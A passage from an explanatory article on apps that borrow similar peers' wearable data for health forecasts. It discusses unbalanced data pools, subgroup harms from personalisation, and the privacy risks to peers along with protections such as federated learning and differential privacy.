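Suppose 5% of an app's users work night shifts. For most users, a morning walk tends to precede a good night's sleep, but for someone coming off a night shift it delays bedtime. The app matches people on age and resting heart rate, which in this made-up example are unrelated to working hours. If the app picks three peers for a night worker from a large pool, the chance that none of them works nights is 0.95³, or about 86%. The model will then learn the day workers' pattern and recommend morning walks. With 20 peers the chance falls to 36%, but on average 19 of them work days.

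The app could instead use only peers who work nights, but a pool of 40 people might include just two. Suppose people's estimated effects of a morning walk vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 25 minutes of sleep. The mean of the two night workers then has a standard error of 18 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for the 38 day workers. The night workers are the better guide only if the two groups' average effects differ by more than about 17 minutes. In a pool of 1,000 with the same proportion of night workers, there would be 50 of them, and a difference of more than 3.4 minutes would be enough. A larger pool therefore helps, but only if the app takes working hours into account when it selects peers.

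### How pools become unbalanced

The imbalance starts with who owns a device. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) describes Fitbit data from a large American health study. Some participants already owned a Fitbit, while others received one free through a scheme to reach people often missed by wearable research.

| | Own Fitbit | Free Fitbit |
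|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Household income below $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.5% | 34.2% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

Matching on race would not remove these differences. White participants walked more than Black participants among people with their own Fitbits (medians of 6,898 and 6,346 steps), but slightly less among those with free ones (5,413 and 5,538).

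*Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* found a much smaller gap in the same programme. Of 633,547 participants, 8.3% had a Fitbit on record. The median household income was $65,999 in the areas where these people lived, compared with $64,848 for the other participants. But the income figures cover whole postal areas, so they hide differences between neighbours. The 52,860 people counted as owners also seem to include some who received free devices, since Patten and colleagues count only about 34,000 who brought their own.

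People who own a device don't always wear it enough to produce usable data. In *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID*, only 82 of 172 patients wore their Fitbits for at least 20 hours a day on seven or more days. Hispanic patients made up 37% of those who met this threshold and 55% of those who didn't. Patients who fell short cited forgetfulness, rashes and difficulty with technology.

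Requiring a minimum length of data history can undo efforts to recruit more widely. *Association of genetic risk and physical activity with incident type 2 diabetes* used All of Us data collected up to October 2023 and excluded anyone with less than six months of Fitbit wear. The programme began giving out Fitbits on a large scale only between April and June of that year, so many recipients could not have met the requirement. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* found that fewer people with free devices had a full year of data, which may reflect when they joined more than how reliably they wore the devices.

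Missing questionnaires remove more people. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) dropped 288 of 938 participants because they had not reported their depression symptoms in each of six reporting weeks. Gala and colleagues required at least 160 records, which excluded 94 of 215 students. If people stop answering when they feel worst, such rules also remove the severe weeks that are most important for training a model.

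Medical records have similar gaps. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes asthma models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. However, another study in the review found no meaningful difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups.

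Measurement can also vary with the equipment. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases* examined models for assessing Parkinson's disease remotely. Even with training data balanced by race, the ratio between groups' prediction rates was 0.48 to 0.58 for device type and 0.54 to 0.70 for dominant hand, where 1 would mean equal rates. The disease may have been more common in some groups than in others, so these ratios don't prove that the sensors were less accurate for some people. The models' recall was similar across groups.

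### When the same behaviour has a different meaning

Adler and colleagues found that behaviour did not predict health in the same way for everyone, which makes an unbalanced pool a bigger problem. They used two weeks of location, phone-use and sleep data to predict whether a person's depression score was high enough to be clinically significant. Their 650 participants came from across the United States and supplied six scores each.

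The model had an AUROC of 0.55, only slightly better than chance. It predicted lower depression risk for people who used their phones more often in the morning. That was correct for people aged 18 to 25, but among those aged 65 to 74, more morning phone use was associated with more depression. Regular daily movement was associated with less depression in families earning $60,000 to $99,999 and with more in families earning under $20,000. One possible reason is that poorer participants were travelling to work during the pandemic, or to appointments required to receive benefits.

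These opposite patterns distorted comparisons between groups. When Adler and colleagues compared a relatively healthy unemployed person with a depressed person from another employment group, the model gave the depressed person the higher risk only 38% of the time. Within the lowest income group, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

Group size was not associated with how well the model worked within a group. Recruiting more people from a small group may therefore achieve little if the model still uses one pattern for everybody. Some individual reversals could be due to chance, since the researchers compared many behaviours across many groups and had only 22 participants aged 65 to 74. They also studied differences between people, not changes within each person.

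*Physical Activity Trajectories Preceding Incident Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (2026) found that All of Us participants became less active than their own usual level several months before a diagnosis of depression, but the pattern varied between demographic groups. *OAK-Mind* (2026) still lists generalisation as a challenge for the field, citing a study in which location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than among students. Small studies can hardly detect poor generalisation. *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression*, a systematic review, reports that samples often have fewer than 100 people, so a group making up 5% of participants would have fewer than five members.

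### Telling the model who belongs to which group

Trying to fix this by giving the model the missing trait can make predictions worse for some of the people who supply it, as Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) show in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. They argue that every group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model without the trait, and that no group should get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to another.

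They tested this on six clinical datasets. The table shows the effect of adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
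| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

On the training data, adding age and sex lowered the overall error by one percentage point but raised it for older women and younger men. The increase among younger men amounts to only one or two people. On the test data, adding age and sex raised the overall error by one point.

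Suriyakumar and colleagues explain one cause with an invented dataset. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men does. A simple model without age or sex predicts that nobody is ill and makes 50 errors. A model that adds one amount of risk for being young and another for being female makes only 24 errors, but all of them are young women it wrongly predicts are ill. It gives them the highest risk because it cannot represent that being both young and female carries no risk.

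A similarity score that adds up separate matches on age and sex has the same weakness. It could give a young woman the records of young men and older women, even if neither group responds as she does.

On four of the six datasets, the most common type of model tested had a statistically significant increase in error for at least one group. Some of these results could be false alarms, because the tests used a 10% significance level and covered several groups in each dataset.

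The paper suggests two remedies, which are to use the model without the trait for the harmed group or to train a separate model on that group's data alone. Among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex raised the error for Black men by 2.7 points, and going back to the simpler model removed that increase. Training only on people with the same trait can help one group a great deal and badly harm another. For Black women in the same dataset, a separate model cut the error from 59% without race and sex to about 26%, according to the paper's table. But in another dataset, separate models raised the error by about 10 points for HIV-positive patients over 30.

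A later test by Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* shows how hard it is to establish who benefits. They added age and race to models of how long intensive-care patients would stay. In the model that predicted whether a stay would exceed three days, this reduced the overall error by 0.26 percentage points but increased the error by 2.2 points among the 696 non-White patients aged 18 to 45. In the model that predicted the length of the stay, predictions improved for all four groups, and improved most for that same group.

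The yes-or-no result came from 13,337 patients. Even with that many, any test for a benefit of 0.2 points in every group would have a worst-case error rate above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The apparent harm to younger non-White patients could be real, but the data are not enough to determine whether adding age and race benefits every group.

### Structured borrowing for smaller Asian cohorts

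Developers can also start from the majority's pattern and adjust it where the smaller group differs. *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Asian participants in two datasets, the UK Biobank and an American intensive-care database. It predicted nine outcomes in each, including diabetes, stroke and death.

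They used Cox models, which estimate how much each risk factor multiplies the rate of an event. In the first step, they fitted models for all nine outcomes to the White participants' data, assuming that the coefficients were mixtures of a few shared patterns. Information about heart failure can then improve the estimates for stroke. The second step uses only the Asian participants' data:

Asian cohort's coefficients = White cohort's coefficients + correction

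A penalty keeps the corrections small unless the Asian participants' data support larger ones. This resembles partial pooling, but the estimates move towards another group's coefficients instead of a common average.

| | UK Biobank | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 150,093 | 15,997 |
| Asian participants | 2,534 | 672 |
| Concordance, ordinary Cox model on Asian data only | 0.733 | 0.628 |
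| Concordance, structured borrowing | 0.766 | 0.658 |
| Outcomes improved | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Concordance, the survival version of AUROC, is the chance that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier also has the higher predicted risk. Yu and colleagues calculated it on Asian participants whose data were not used in fitting, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 random seeds.

Pooling everyone's data, or applying the White participants' model unchanged, helped with some outcomes and hurt with others. One or both of these approaches did worse than using Asian data alone for type 2 diabetes in the UK Biobank and for kidney disease linked to high blood pressure in intensive care. Asian participants made up only 1.7% of the combined UK Biobank data, so they had little influence on the pooled model's fit.

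The improvement comes from borrowing both from White participants and between outcomes, and the main comparison, with an ordinary Cox model, doesn't separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues also didn't test calibration, so the method may rank Asian patients correctly by risk but overestimate or underestimate the risk for all of them. They warn that "Asian" is a broad category and that differences between the cohorts may reflect access to healthcare or how hospitals took measurements. The intensive-care outcomes were diagnoses recorded during the stay, and some of those diseases had probably begun long before admission.

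### What developers can do

More diverse recruitment addresses the shortage directly, and the free Fitbits show that it can change who is in a dataset. The largest pools now include many people from even small groups. Google Research trained *SensorFM* on wearable signals from five million people, so a group making up 0.1% of them would have 5,000 members. But those signals came without health labels. Forecasting depression also requires symptom ratings, which far fewer people supply, and a model that allows patterns to differ between groups.

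As another safeguard, an app can require a minimum number of close peers before borrowing their data. If 5% of people in the pool work nights, the app would need a pool of about 200 to find ten peers who do. But this rule doesn't protect night workers if the similarity score ignores working hours, because they then appear to have plenty of close peers. A strict minimum also prevents the app from borrowing data for people from small groups, including those whom imperfect peers would have helped.

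When a person doesn't have enough peers, the app can fall back on their own data. Adler and colleagues tried a personalised model that used sensor data and other people's records, and it had an AUROC of 0.68. Using each participant's first depression questionnaire score as the prediction gave more than 0.80. Repeating an earlier score isn't possible for outcomes such as death in intensive care.

Whichever option they choose, developers should report errors by group and by severity, since a low average error can hide poor recall for severe symptoms. The groups should include combinations such as older women, and developers should state how many people are in each.

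Small groups limit what such reports can establish. By Cornelis and colleagues' formula, testing whether a yes-or-no prediction gains five points in accuracy requires at least 645 people in each of four equal groups to keep the worst-case error rate below 25%. For a two-point gain, the minimum is about 4,000 per group. Developers should still publish uncertain results, because later studies can combine them.

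Despite these cautions, under-represented people may gain most from borrowing because their alternatives are worse. Results from the Asian cohorts support this when the alternative is a model trained only on a small group. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, structured borrowing also helped most when the target group was small and differed moderately from the larger group.

The objection is weaker when the alternative is the person's own history, which can be just as long for a member of a small group as for anyone else. In the earlier heart-rate example, giving the group half the weight more than doubled the squared error after four days for a person 9 bpm from the average. After one day, the same borrowing would reduce that person's error from 36 to about 29, but after two days it would raise it from 18 to about 25.

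Even data from badly matched peers can help when a person first starts using the app, provided the app quickly gives that data less weight. Developers can estimate how quickly to do this from earlier users in that person's group, if they have recruited enough of them.

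## What borrowing can reveal about peers

Peers take on a privacy risk for someone else's forecast and don't benefit from it themselves. Suppose one of the woman's three peers is a man who has worn his watch for a year and rated his mood every evening. The app uses his records to fit her model. What other people could learn about him depends on which part of the system they can see.

### Where a peer's record goes

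| Stage | What it contains about him | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | His full history and the traits used for matching | Staff, business partners, anyone who breaks in |
| Similarity calculation | His score against every other user, often with an embedding | Staff, and readers if researchers publish it |
| Fitted model | Patterns from his records, and sometimes the records themselves | Staff, and the woman if the model runs on her phone |
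| Forecasts | A pull towards his values | The woman and anyone she shares them with |
| Explanations | Facts about the matched group, such as sleep habits or diagnoses | The woman and anyone she shares them with |

The store contains the most information about peers. The loneliness dataset that Yang and colleagues used includes location, app use, communication logs, sleep stages and heart-rate variability from phones and wearables, along with the loneliness ratings. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for research on emotion, includes heart rate for every second and step counts for every minute. Before releasing it, the researchers shifted each participant's longitude by a fixed random amount and replaced phone numbers with codes, but these measures don't alter the heart-rate or step data.

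How much of the training data a fitted model contains depends on its type. A linear regression keeps only its coefficients. A nearest-neighbour method keeps the training records, because it looks up the most similar ones for each forecast, and a support vector machine keeps some of them. A decision tree can nearly reproduce a record. If the man is the only person in the training data who ever walked 25,000 steps in a day, and the tree has a separate branch for such days, its forecast for the woman after such a day will be the mood he recorded after his.

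### Why fewer peers means more exposure

Three equally weighted peers each supply a third of the borrowed data. If the man's average heart rate rose by 6 bpm, the peers' average would rise by 2 bpm. If the app gave the peers half the total weight, the woman's estimate would rise by 1 bpm. The same 6 bpm rise would raise a population average of 10,000 people by 0.0006 bpm.

Suppose the app shows her that people like her average 64 bpm. If she knows that the other two peers average 60 and 62, she can work out that he averages 70. Rounding the group average to the nearest whole number hardly protects him, because she can still place his own average between 68.5 and 71.5. With 10,000 people, she would need to know the other 9,999 averages, and the same rounding would leave a range of 10,000 bpm for his, which is too wide to be useful.

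Unequal weights can expose one peer even more. Yang and colleagues found that their learned weights concentrated on a small subset of participants. With a single peer, as in the study by Gala and colleagues, the "personal" model is a model of that peer. Lee and colleagues used the death rate among the ten most similar patients as a forecast, so each of those ten patients' outcomes changed the forecast by ten percentage points.

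Adding peers reduces each one's influence on the model, but it doesn't make the stored records any safer. The app has to keep many people's records, including those of people it never selects, to search for matches.

### Recognising people without their names

Removing names from the store may not be enough to hide who the peers are, because wearable signals can identify people. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies on identifying people from such signals. Success rates were typically 86% to 100%, and 1 to 300 seconds of recording could be enough to identify someone.

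These figures probably overstate the risk in a large database. The review included only studies that demonstrated identification, and all but four had fewer than 100 participants. Identifying one person is much easier in a group that small than among many thousands.

In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied a much larger group of 14,451 people who had worn activity monitors on their hips for an American health survey. The researchers imagined an employer that has named activity data from a wellness programme and receives nameless health records from a healthcare provider. To test whether the employer could match the two, they trained a model on each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday and used it to recognise the same person on Thursday and Friday. The model could also use each person's age,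 sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth.

| Information used | Adults matched correctly, 2003–2004 survey |
|---|---|
| Activity in 20-minute blocks | 6% |
| Activity, age and sex | 32% |
| Six demographic facts | 81% |
| Six demographic facts and daily activity totals | 87% |
| Six demographic facts and activity in 20-minute blocks | 95% |

Activity data alone identified about 280 of the 4,720 adults, whereas guessing would be expected to identify one. Most of the success came from the demographic facts, so the often-quoted figure of 95% is weak evidence of how well activity data alone identifies people. The two sets of activity data also came from the same week and the same device, which probably made matching easier than it would be months later.

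Recording traits such as age, ethnicity and working hours helps apps that borrow data find suitable peers, but it also makes records easier to recognise, even without names. People from small groups are the easiest to identify. If a pool of 40 people includes only two night workers, anyone who knows that a particular member works nights can narrow the search for that person's record to two.

More detailed movement data can identify people without demographic facts. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) used wrist movements recorded 80 times a second during everyday life. With a few minutes of walking per person, their best model placed the right person in the top 1% of candidates 96% of the time. There were more than 10,000 candidates, so the top 1% still included over 100 people.

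Walking patterns also seem to change, or at least to look different on another day. In an earlier dataset of 153 people, the same team's method correctly identified 98%, but only 54% when the two recordings were at least a week apart. Heart signals may be more stable. One study in the review by Chikwetu and colleagues identified people almost perfectly from single heartbeats recorded up to six months after the training data, but it had only five participants.

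Most apps that borrow data use daily summaries, such as hours slept, instead of raw signals. The tests with daily activity totals are therefore a better guide to these apps' risk than the studies of walking or heartbeats.

Matching two nameless records doesn't identify anyone. Chikwetu and colleagues stress that re-identification also requires a dataset with identities attached. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, a later review, uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for results from fitness trackers.

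### Detecting whose records trained a model

Membership inference means working out from a model or its outputs whether a person's records were used to train it. This is often possible because models tend to be slightly more accurate on their training records than on new ones. Membership is most sensitive when everyone in the training data has something in common. If all the peers came from a depression clinic, learning that someone was one of them would reveal that they had been a patient there.

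No one appears to have published a test of membership inference on a health model fitted to data from a few similar peers. Yang and colleagues don't report one for their method. The evidence comes from other systems, so it can only suggest how large the risk might be.

In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino and colleagues showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's purchases from an online shop could sometimes infer others by watching how the shop's public recommendations changed. They also described how recommendations based on a few similar users could expose one user's history.

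The closest modern test in group size is *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained some forecasting models on hospital brain recordings from 20 people and others on the electricity use of 20 households. They then tried to distinguish these people and households from 20 others of each kind that the models had never seen. The attacker had all of the target's records, could request forecasts freely, and knew how the model was designed and trained.

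The table shows the share of members that the best method in each case detected without any false alarms. The stronger attacker could also train comparison models with and without the target's records, while the weaker one had to train them on other people's data.

| Data | Forecasting model | Stronger attacker | Weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | N-HiTS | 100% | 42% |
| Brain recordings | LSTM | 41% | 19% |
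| Household electricity | N-HiTS | 73% | 13% |
| Household electricity | LSTM | 38% | 9% |

The attacks became less successful as the researchers added households to the electricity data, which is expected from the arithmetic for small groups. The attacks raised no false alarms, but each run included only 20 non-members, so false alarms might not be rare in a larger population.

Checking one record at a time would have missed much of the risk. One method detected only 7% of individual brain-recording segments at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but it detected every member when it combined all of each person's segments. Wearable users also supply many records each, so developers should test whether an attacker can detect both a person and a single day of that person's data.

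Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested networks that convert heart recordings into embeddings. Their attack averages a person's embeddings and measures how close the result is to those of known members of the training set. A search for similar peers uses nearly the same calculation, so an app that shares its embeddings with partners may also give them what they need to detect members.

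At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found every member of two small datasets when used against both networks of one type. One of these datasets consists of patients with congestive heart failure, so identifying someone as a member would reveal their diagnosis. In the dataset with the most recordings, the attack found only 26% to 28% of members when used against the same two networks. Hiding the embeddings did not remove the risk, since an attack that used only one score per recording found up to 80% of members in one small dataset.

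The attack may have detected differences between recording devices more than between people, because the non-members' data came from other datasets, recorded with different devices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that revealing which institution someone's data came from can be harmful too.

### Memorisation in large hospital models

Hospital models trained on many thousands of patients seem to reveal much less about each one. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports six tests of a model that generates the next events in a patient's record. The membership test, on 10,000 records, found no significant difference between patients in the training data and other patients.

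They also tested whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses. They had it generate records for each patient and treated a diagnosis that appeared in more than 30% of them as a warning. Given only a patient's age, the model never passed that threshold. Given the first 50 entries in each patient's record, with any direct mention of the condition removed, it passed the threshold for mental health conditions in 202 patients, and about 72% of those predictions were correct.

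A model can correctly predict a diagnosis without leaking a patient's data. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a low count of a certain immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. A doctor could infer the same thing without having seen that patient's file. But the model also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged such cases for further checks and recommend extra caution with rare diagnoses and patients over 85, because a leak about someone in a small group is easier to trace to that person.

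Comparing a model's output for training patients and unseen patients helps to separate memorisation from inference. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on 228,508 patients. They gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, then let it continue the record. For patients with a depression diagnosis, the model generated that diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations if they were in the training data and 16.8% if they were not. The prompts were short, so the test could have missed memorised details that longer prompts would have revealed.

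They then added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record and trained a similar model. Nothing in a medical history can predict a random label, so the model could only do better than chance by memorising the labels. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for unseen ones, so the model had memorised the labels only weakly.

Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained another model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered those patients' labels perfectly. This shows how much a model can memorise from a small group. But they changed both the number of patients and the degree of overtraining, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference between the models was due to group size.

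An app with three peers is much closer in size to the 20-person forecasting models than to these hospital models. But it may show its user only one rounded forecast a day, which gives an attacker far less information.

### Tables of who resembles whom

Similarity scores can reveal information even if nobody sees the underlying records. Yang and colleagues published a chart of the similarity scores between participants, in addition to the chart of learned weights mentioned earlier. Both charts label people by ID number, and the text singles out one participant whose model relied heavily on another's data.

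An ID number doesn't name anyone, but participants in a small study may know one another. A reader who recognises one person can see from the chart who else resembles them. That resemblance can be sensitive because the scores come from a network trained to predict outcomes such as loneliness. Two people with a high score between them may well have similar levels of loneliness. If one of them has told friends about feeling very lonely during the study, those friends could use the chart to guess who else felt that way.

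A table of scores can also link datasets. If researchers use the same ID numbers in a chart and in a shared dataset, anyone who recognises a person in the chart can find their records. Even if the ID numbers are changed, somebody with the original data may be able to recognise a person by their pattern of scores against everyone else.

The learned weights are a less reliable clue, because they can favour people who are merely easy to predict. A reader could therefore link two people who have little in common and start a false rumour about someone's mental health, which can do as much harm as a true one.

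### Guessing a diagnosis from the match

Matching can also expose the target person. Suppose 5% of an app's users have depression, and the app puts 70% of them in a peer group associated with low mood, along with 10% of everyone else. Anyone who learns that the woman is in that group can raise their estimate of her chance of having depression from 5% to 27%. Nearly three quarters of the group would not have depression, but an employer or insurer might still act on that estimate.

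An explanation can have the same effect. If the app shows that most of the people it matched her with have diabetes, anyone who sees her screen may suspect that she has it too. If it shows that all of them do, and she knows the man is one of her peers, she has learned his diagnosis without seeing any of his records.

### Outsiders, insiders and breaches

A stranger who downloads the app is poorly placed to learn about the man, because they see only their own forecasts and probably don't know who their peers are. The attackers in the membership tests had far more information, including the person's own recordings. Someone who already has those recordings would mainly learn that he took part, which matters most when taking part implies a diagnosis.

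Friends and colleagues may have a better chance, because they know things about him that a stranger doesn't. In a small study at one university, they might also know who took part.

Company staff may be able to open the data store, see the similarity scores and look up the names on the accounts, without having to infer anything. A thief who copies the store gets much of the same information. The review *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* reports that audits of wearable systems have found insecure transmission, unencrypted storage and weak authentication. It adds that European and American privacy laws only partly cover consumer wellness devices.

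Data can also leave the company legally. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* warns that manufacturers are very likely to share or sell users' data, often after removing names. It cites a survey of 106 people who used a medical or fitness app or device, in which 53% did not know how their information was transmitted, stored or handled. Many peers may therefore not know that they are lending their data. A buyer that already has named records of the same people, like the employer in Na and colleagues' scenario, would find it much easier to identify them than someone who can only use the app.

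The share of this risk that comes from borrowing depends on what the company would store anyway. If it already keeps everyone's records in one place, a breach would expose them whether or not the app borrows. But a personal-only model can run entirely on the user's phone, and adding peers to such an app could mean creating a new central store of health records.

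## Protections for peers and what they cost

A developer has several ways to protect the man whose records help fit the woman's model. Each hides his data from different people but still leaves something visible.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Names, contact details, account numbers | Anyone who sees the shared store | Traits and signals that may identify him |
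| Federated learning | His raw records | The company's server | Model updates, and often similarity scores |
| Encrypted matching | His records and traits during the calculation | The company and other users | The answer |
| Differential privacy | How much his data changed a result | Anyone who sees the result | Group patterns, and his raw data to whoever adds the noise |
| Synthetic peers | His actual records | Users and outside researchers | Anything the generator copied from him |

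### Removing identifiers

Deleting names takes little effort and stops casual snooping. Under HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way the remaining data could identify someone. The list includes phone numbers and dates more exact than the year, but not daily steps or hours of sleep. In the activity-monitor study by Na and colleagues, six demographic facts were enough to match 81% of adults.

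Stricter anonymising blurs or drops such traits, which the app needs to find good peers. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) describes a test on 50,000 artificial cancer records in which anonymising removed a patient variable the researchers had meant to use. An app that dropped working hours for the same reason could no longer match night workers with one another.

### Keeping records on phones

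In federated learning, each person's records stay on their own phone. A server sends a model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back the changed coefficients, which the server averages before starting another round.

*Learning From Others Without Sacrificing Privacy* (Liu, Goetz and colleagues, 2021) simulated this with recordings from 15 people who each wore a chest sensor for about 36 minutes. The models had to recognise whether a person was doing a neutral, stressful or amusing task. Some versions included two adjustable numbers specific to each person, which never have to leave the phone.

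| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central, with personal numbers | 93.2% |
| Federated, with personal numbers | 92.8% |
| Personal-only | 90.2% |
| Central, same for everyone | 88.8% |
| Federated, same for everyone | 85.9% |

Federated training lowered performance by less than half a percentage point when the model included personal numbers. Without them, the federated model did worse than models trained on each person's data alone, so personalisation mattered more than where the records were kept. The test was fairly easy, because its data came from the last third of the same tasks that supplied the training data.

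Later studies found mixed results on whether federated training performs worse than central training. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) cites a smartwatch study that used the same dataset and found a performance gap between the two. In *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026), federated training was slightly more accurate on one set of heart recordings (54.0% against 53.2%), and central training was better on another.

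Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) report in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* that a personalised federated model, with an AUROC of 0.744, predicted students' moods better than a centrally trained model. Each "client" was a country, with the records of 17 to 52 students kept in one place. This avoids sending data across borders, but it doesn't hide a student's records from whoever runs the national store.

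*Privacy and personalisation* (Hinchliffe, Hiden and colleagues, 2026) simulated one device per person for 89 people with Parkinson's disease. The models used one day of walking data at a time to predict a movement score from 0 to 132. For new patients, the mean error was 10.4 points with central training and 10.2 with federated training. The federated figure is misleading because that model predicted a score of about 40 for everyone.

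One reason was that a patient's sex never varies within one phone's data, so the local models learned to ignore it. To fix this, the researchers used augmentation, which put the records of 8% of the training participants on every device and gave the patient's own records four times their weight. This reduced the error for new patients to 9.3 but raised it from 4.8 to 6.8 for patients already in the system. The 4.8 and 6.8 are probably too low, because all seven days of a visit had the same score and could be split between the training and test data. Hinchliffe and colleagues argue that augmentation preserves privacy because the records are never transmitted during use. But it places some people's records in every other participant's home, and doesn't protect those records from someone who opens up a device.

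### What leaves the phone

Hinchliffe and colleagues also argue that even the engineers who built such a system could learn nothing meaningful from the coefficients it sends. But *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of federated learning for HIV screening, warns that coefficients and updates may still reveal information about the training data. The warning is better founded, because an attacker's software can extract information from a network's coefficients even if a person can't interpret them.

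A technique called secure aggregation limits this risk by revealing only the total of many phones' updates to the server. But similarity-based methods usually need to compare people one at a time. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which the records stay on the phones but the company's server keeps a table of how similar every pair of participants is.

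*Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (A V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) goes further by sending participants' models to one another's devices. Each device runs the other models on its own data, compares their predictions and coefficients with those of its own model, and averages the models that are similar enough. It then trains its own model to stay close to both this average and the overall one. Accuracy at recognising physical activities was 73.3% with only a participant's own data, 76.6% with ordinary federated learning and 81.9% with this method. The study simulated its 100 participants by dividing a dataset unevenly, so the gain may differ for real people.

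This exposes the man more than ordinary federated learning would, because strangers' phones receive a model fitted mainly to him instead of an average over many people.

Other methods exchange summaries. In *FB-NLL* (2026), users share the main directions in which their data vary, which would show, for example, that someone's steps and mood tend to rise together. The paper describes this as preserving privacy because no raw data leave the device, but this does not formally guarantee privacy. In the method by Asadi and colleagues, one phone requests another's current average. If the man's average is 64 bpm after 10 days and 65 bpm after 11, anyone who receives both can work out that he recorded 75 bpm on day 11 (11 × 65 − 10 × 64).

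### Matching on encrypted data

Encryption can hide these summaries during the comparison. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) describes secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs.

A simple version splits each number into random parts. Suppose the man's average is 70 bpm. His phone sends 512 to one server and −442 to another, and neither number alone reveals his average. The other two peers do the same with their averages of 60 and 62. Each server adds the parts it receives, and the two totals sum to 192, for a group average of 64. Calculating a similarity score requires multiplication as well as addition, so the servers have to exchange more messages. Homomorphic encryption instead lets one server calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but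 it usually takes much more computation.

Neither method changes the accuracy of the match, apart from small rounding errors, but the result can still reveal information about the man. The woman can work out his average if she knows the other two, for example because she created both of those accounts herself. A dishonest user could also submit a series of invented profiles and note which ones match him. Both methods also require that the servers not collude, because together they could reconstruct every input.

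Liu and colleagues mention an earlier system that finds similar patients by hashing, which converts each record into a code. The system works only if similar patients get similar codes, so the codes partly reveal which patients are alike.

### Adding noise to the answer

Differential privacy protects the answer itself. Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one person's data replaced. A randomised calculation *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *O*,

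Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When ε is 1 and δ is 0, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with the man's real data as with someone else's. An observer who thought two possible values for him were equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either, whatever else the observer knew. When ε is 10, this limit rises to more than 99.99%.

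Suppose an app releases the average heart rate of *k* peers and limits every value to a range of 80 bpm. Replacing one peer can change the average by at most 80/*k*. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise with a scale of 80/(*k*ε), which is also the average size of the noise. At an ε of 1, the scale is about 27 bpm for three peers and 0.27 bpm for 300.

This is why close matching conflicts with strong privacy. In a constructed example, the three closest peers differ from the woman by 1 bpm on average, the closest 30 by 2 and the closest 300 by 3. The peers have long histories, so their averages have no other error. Her own mean has a squared error of 9 after four days, and the app gives the peers the best possible weight when it combines their average with hers.

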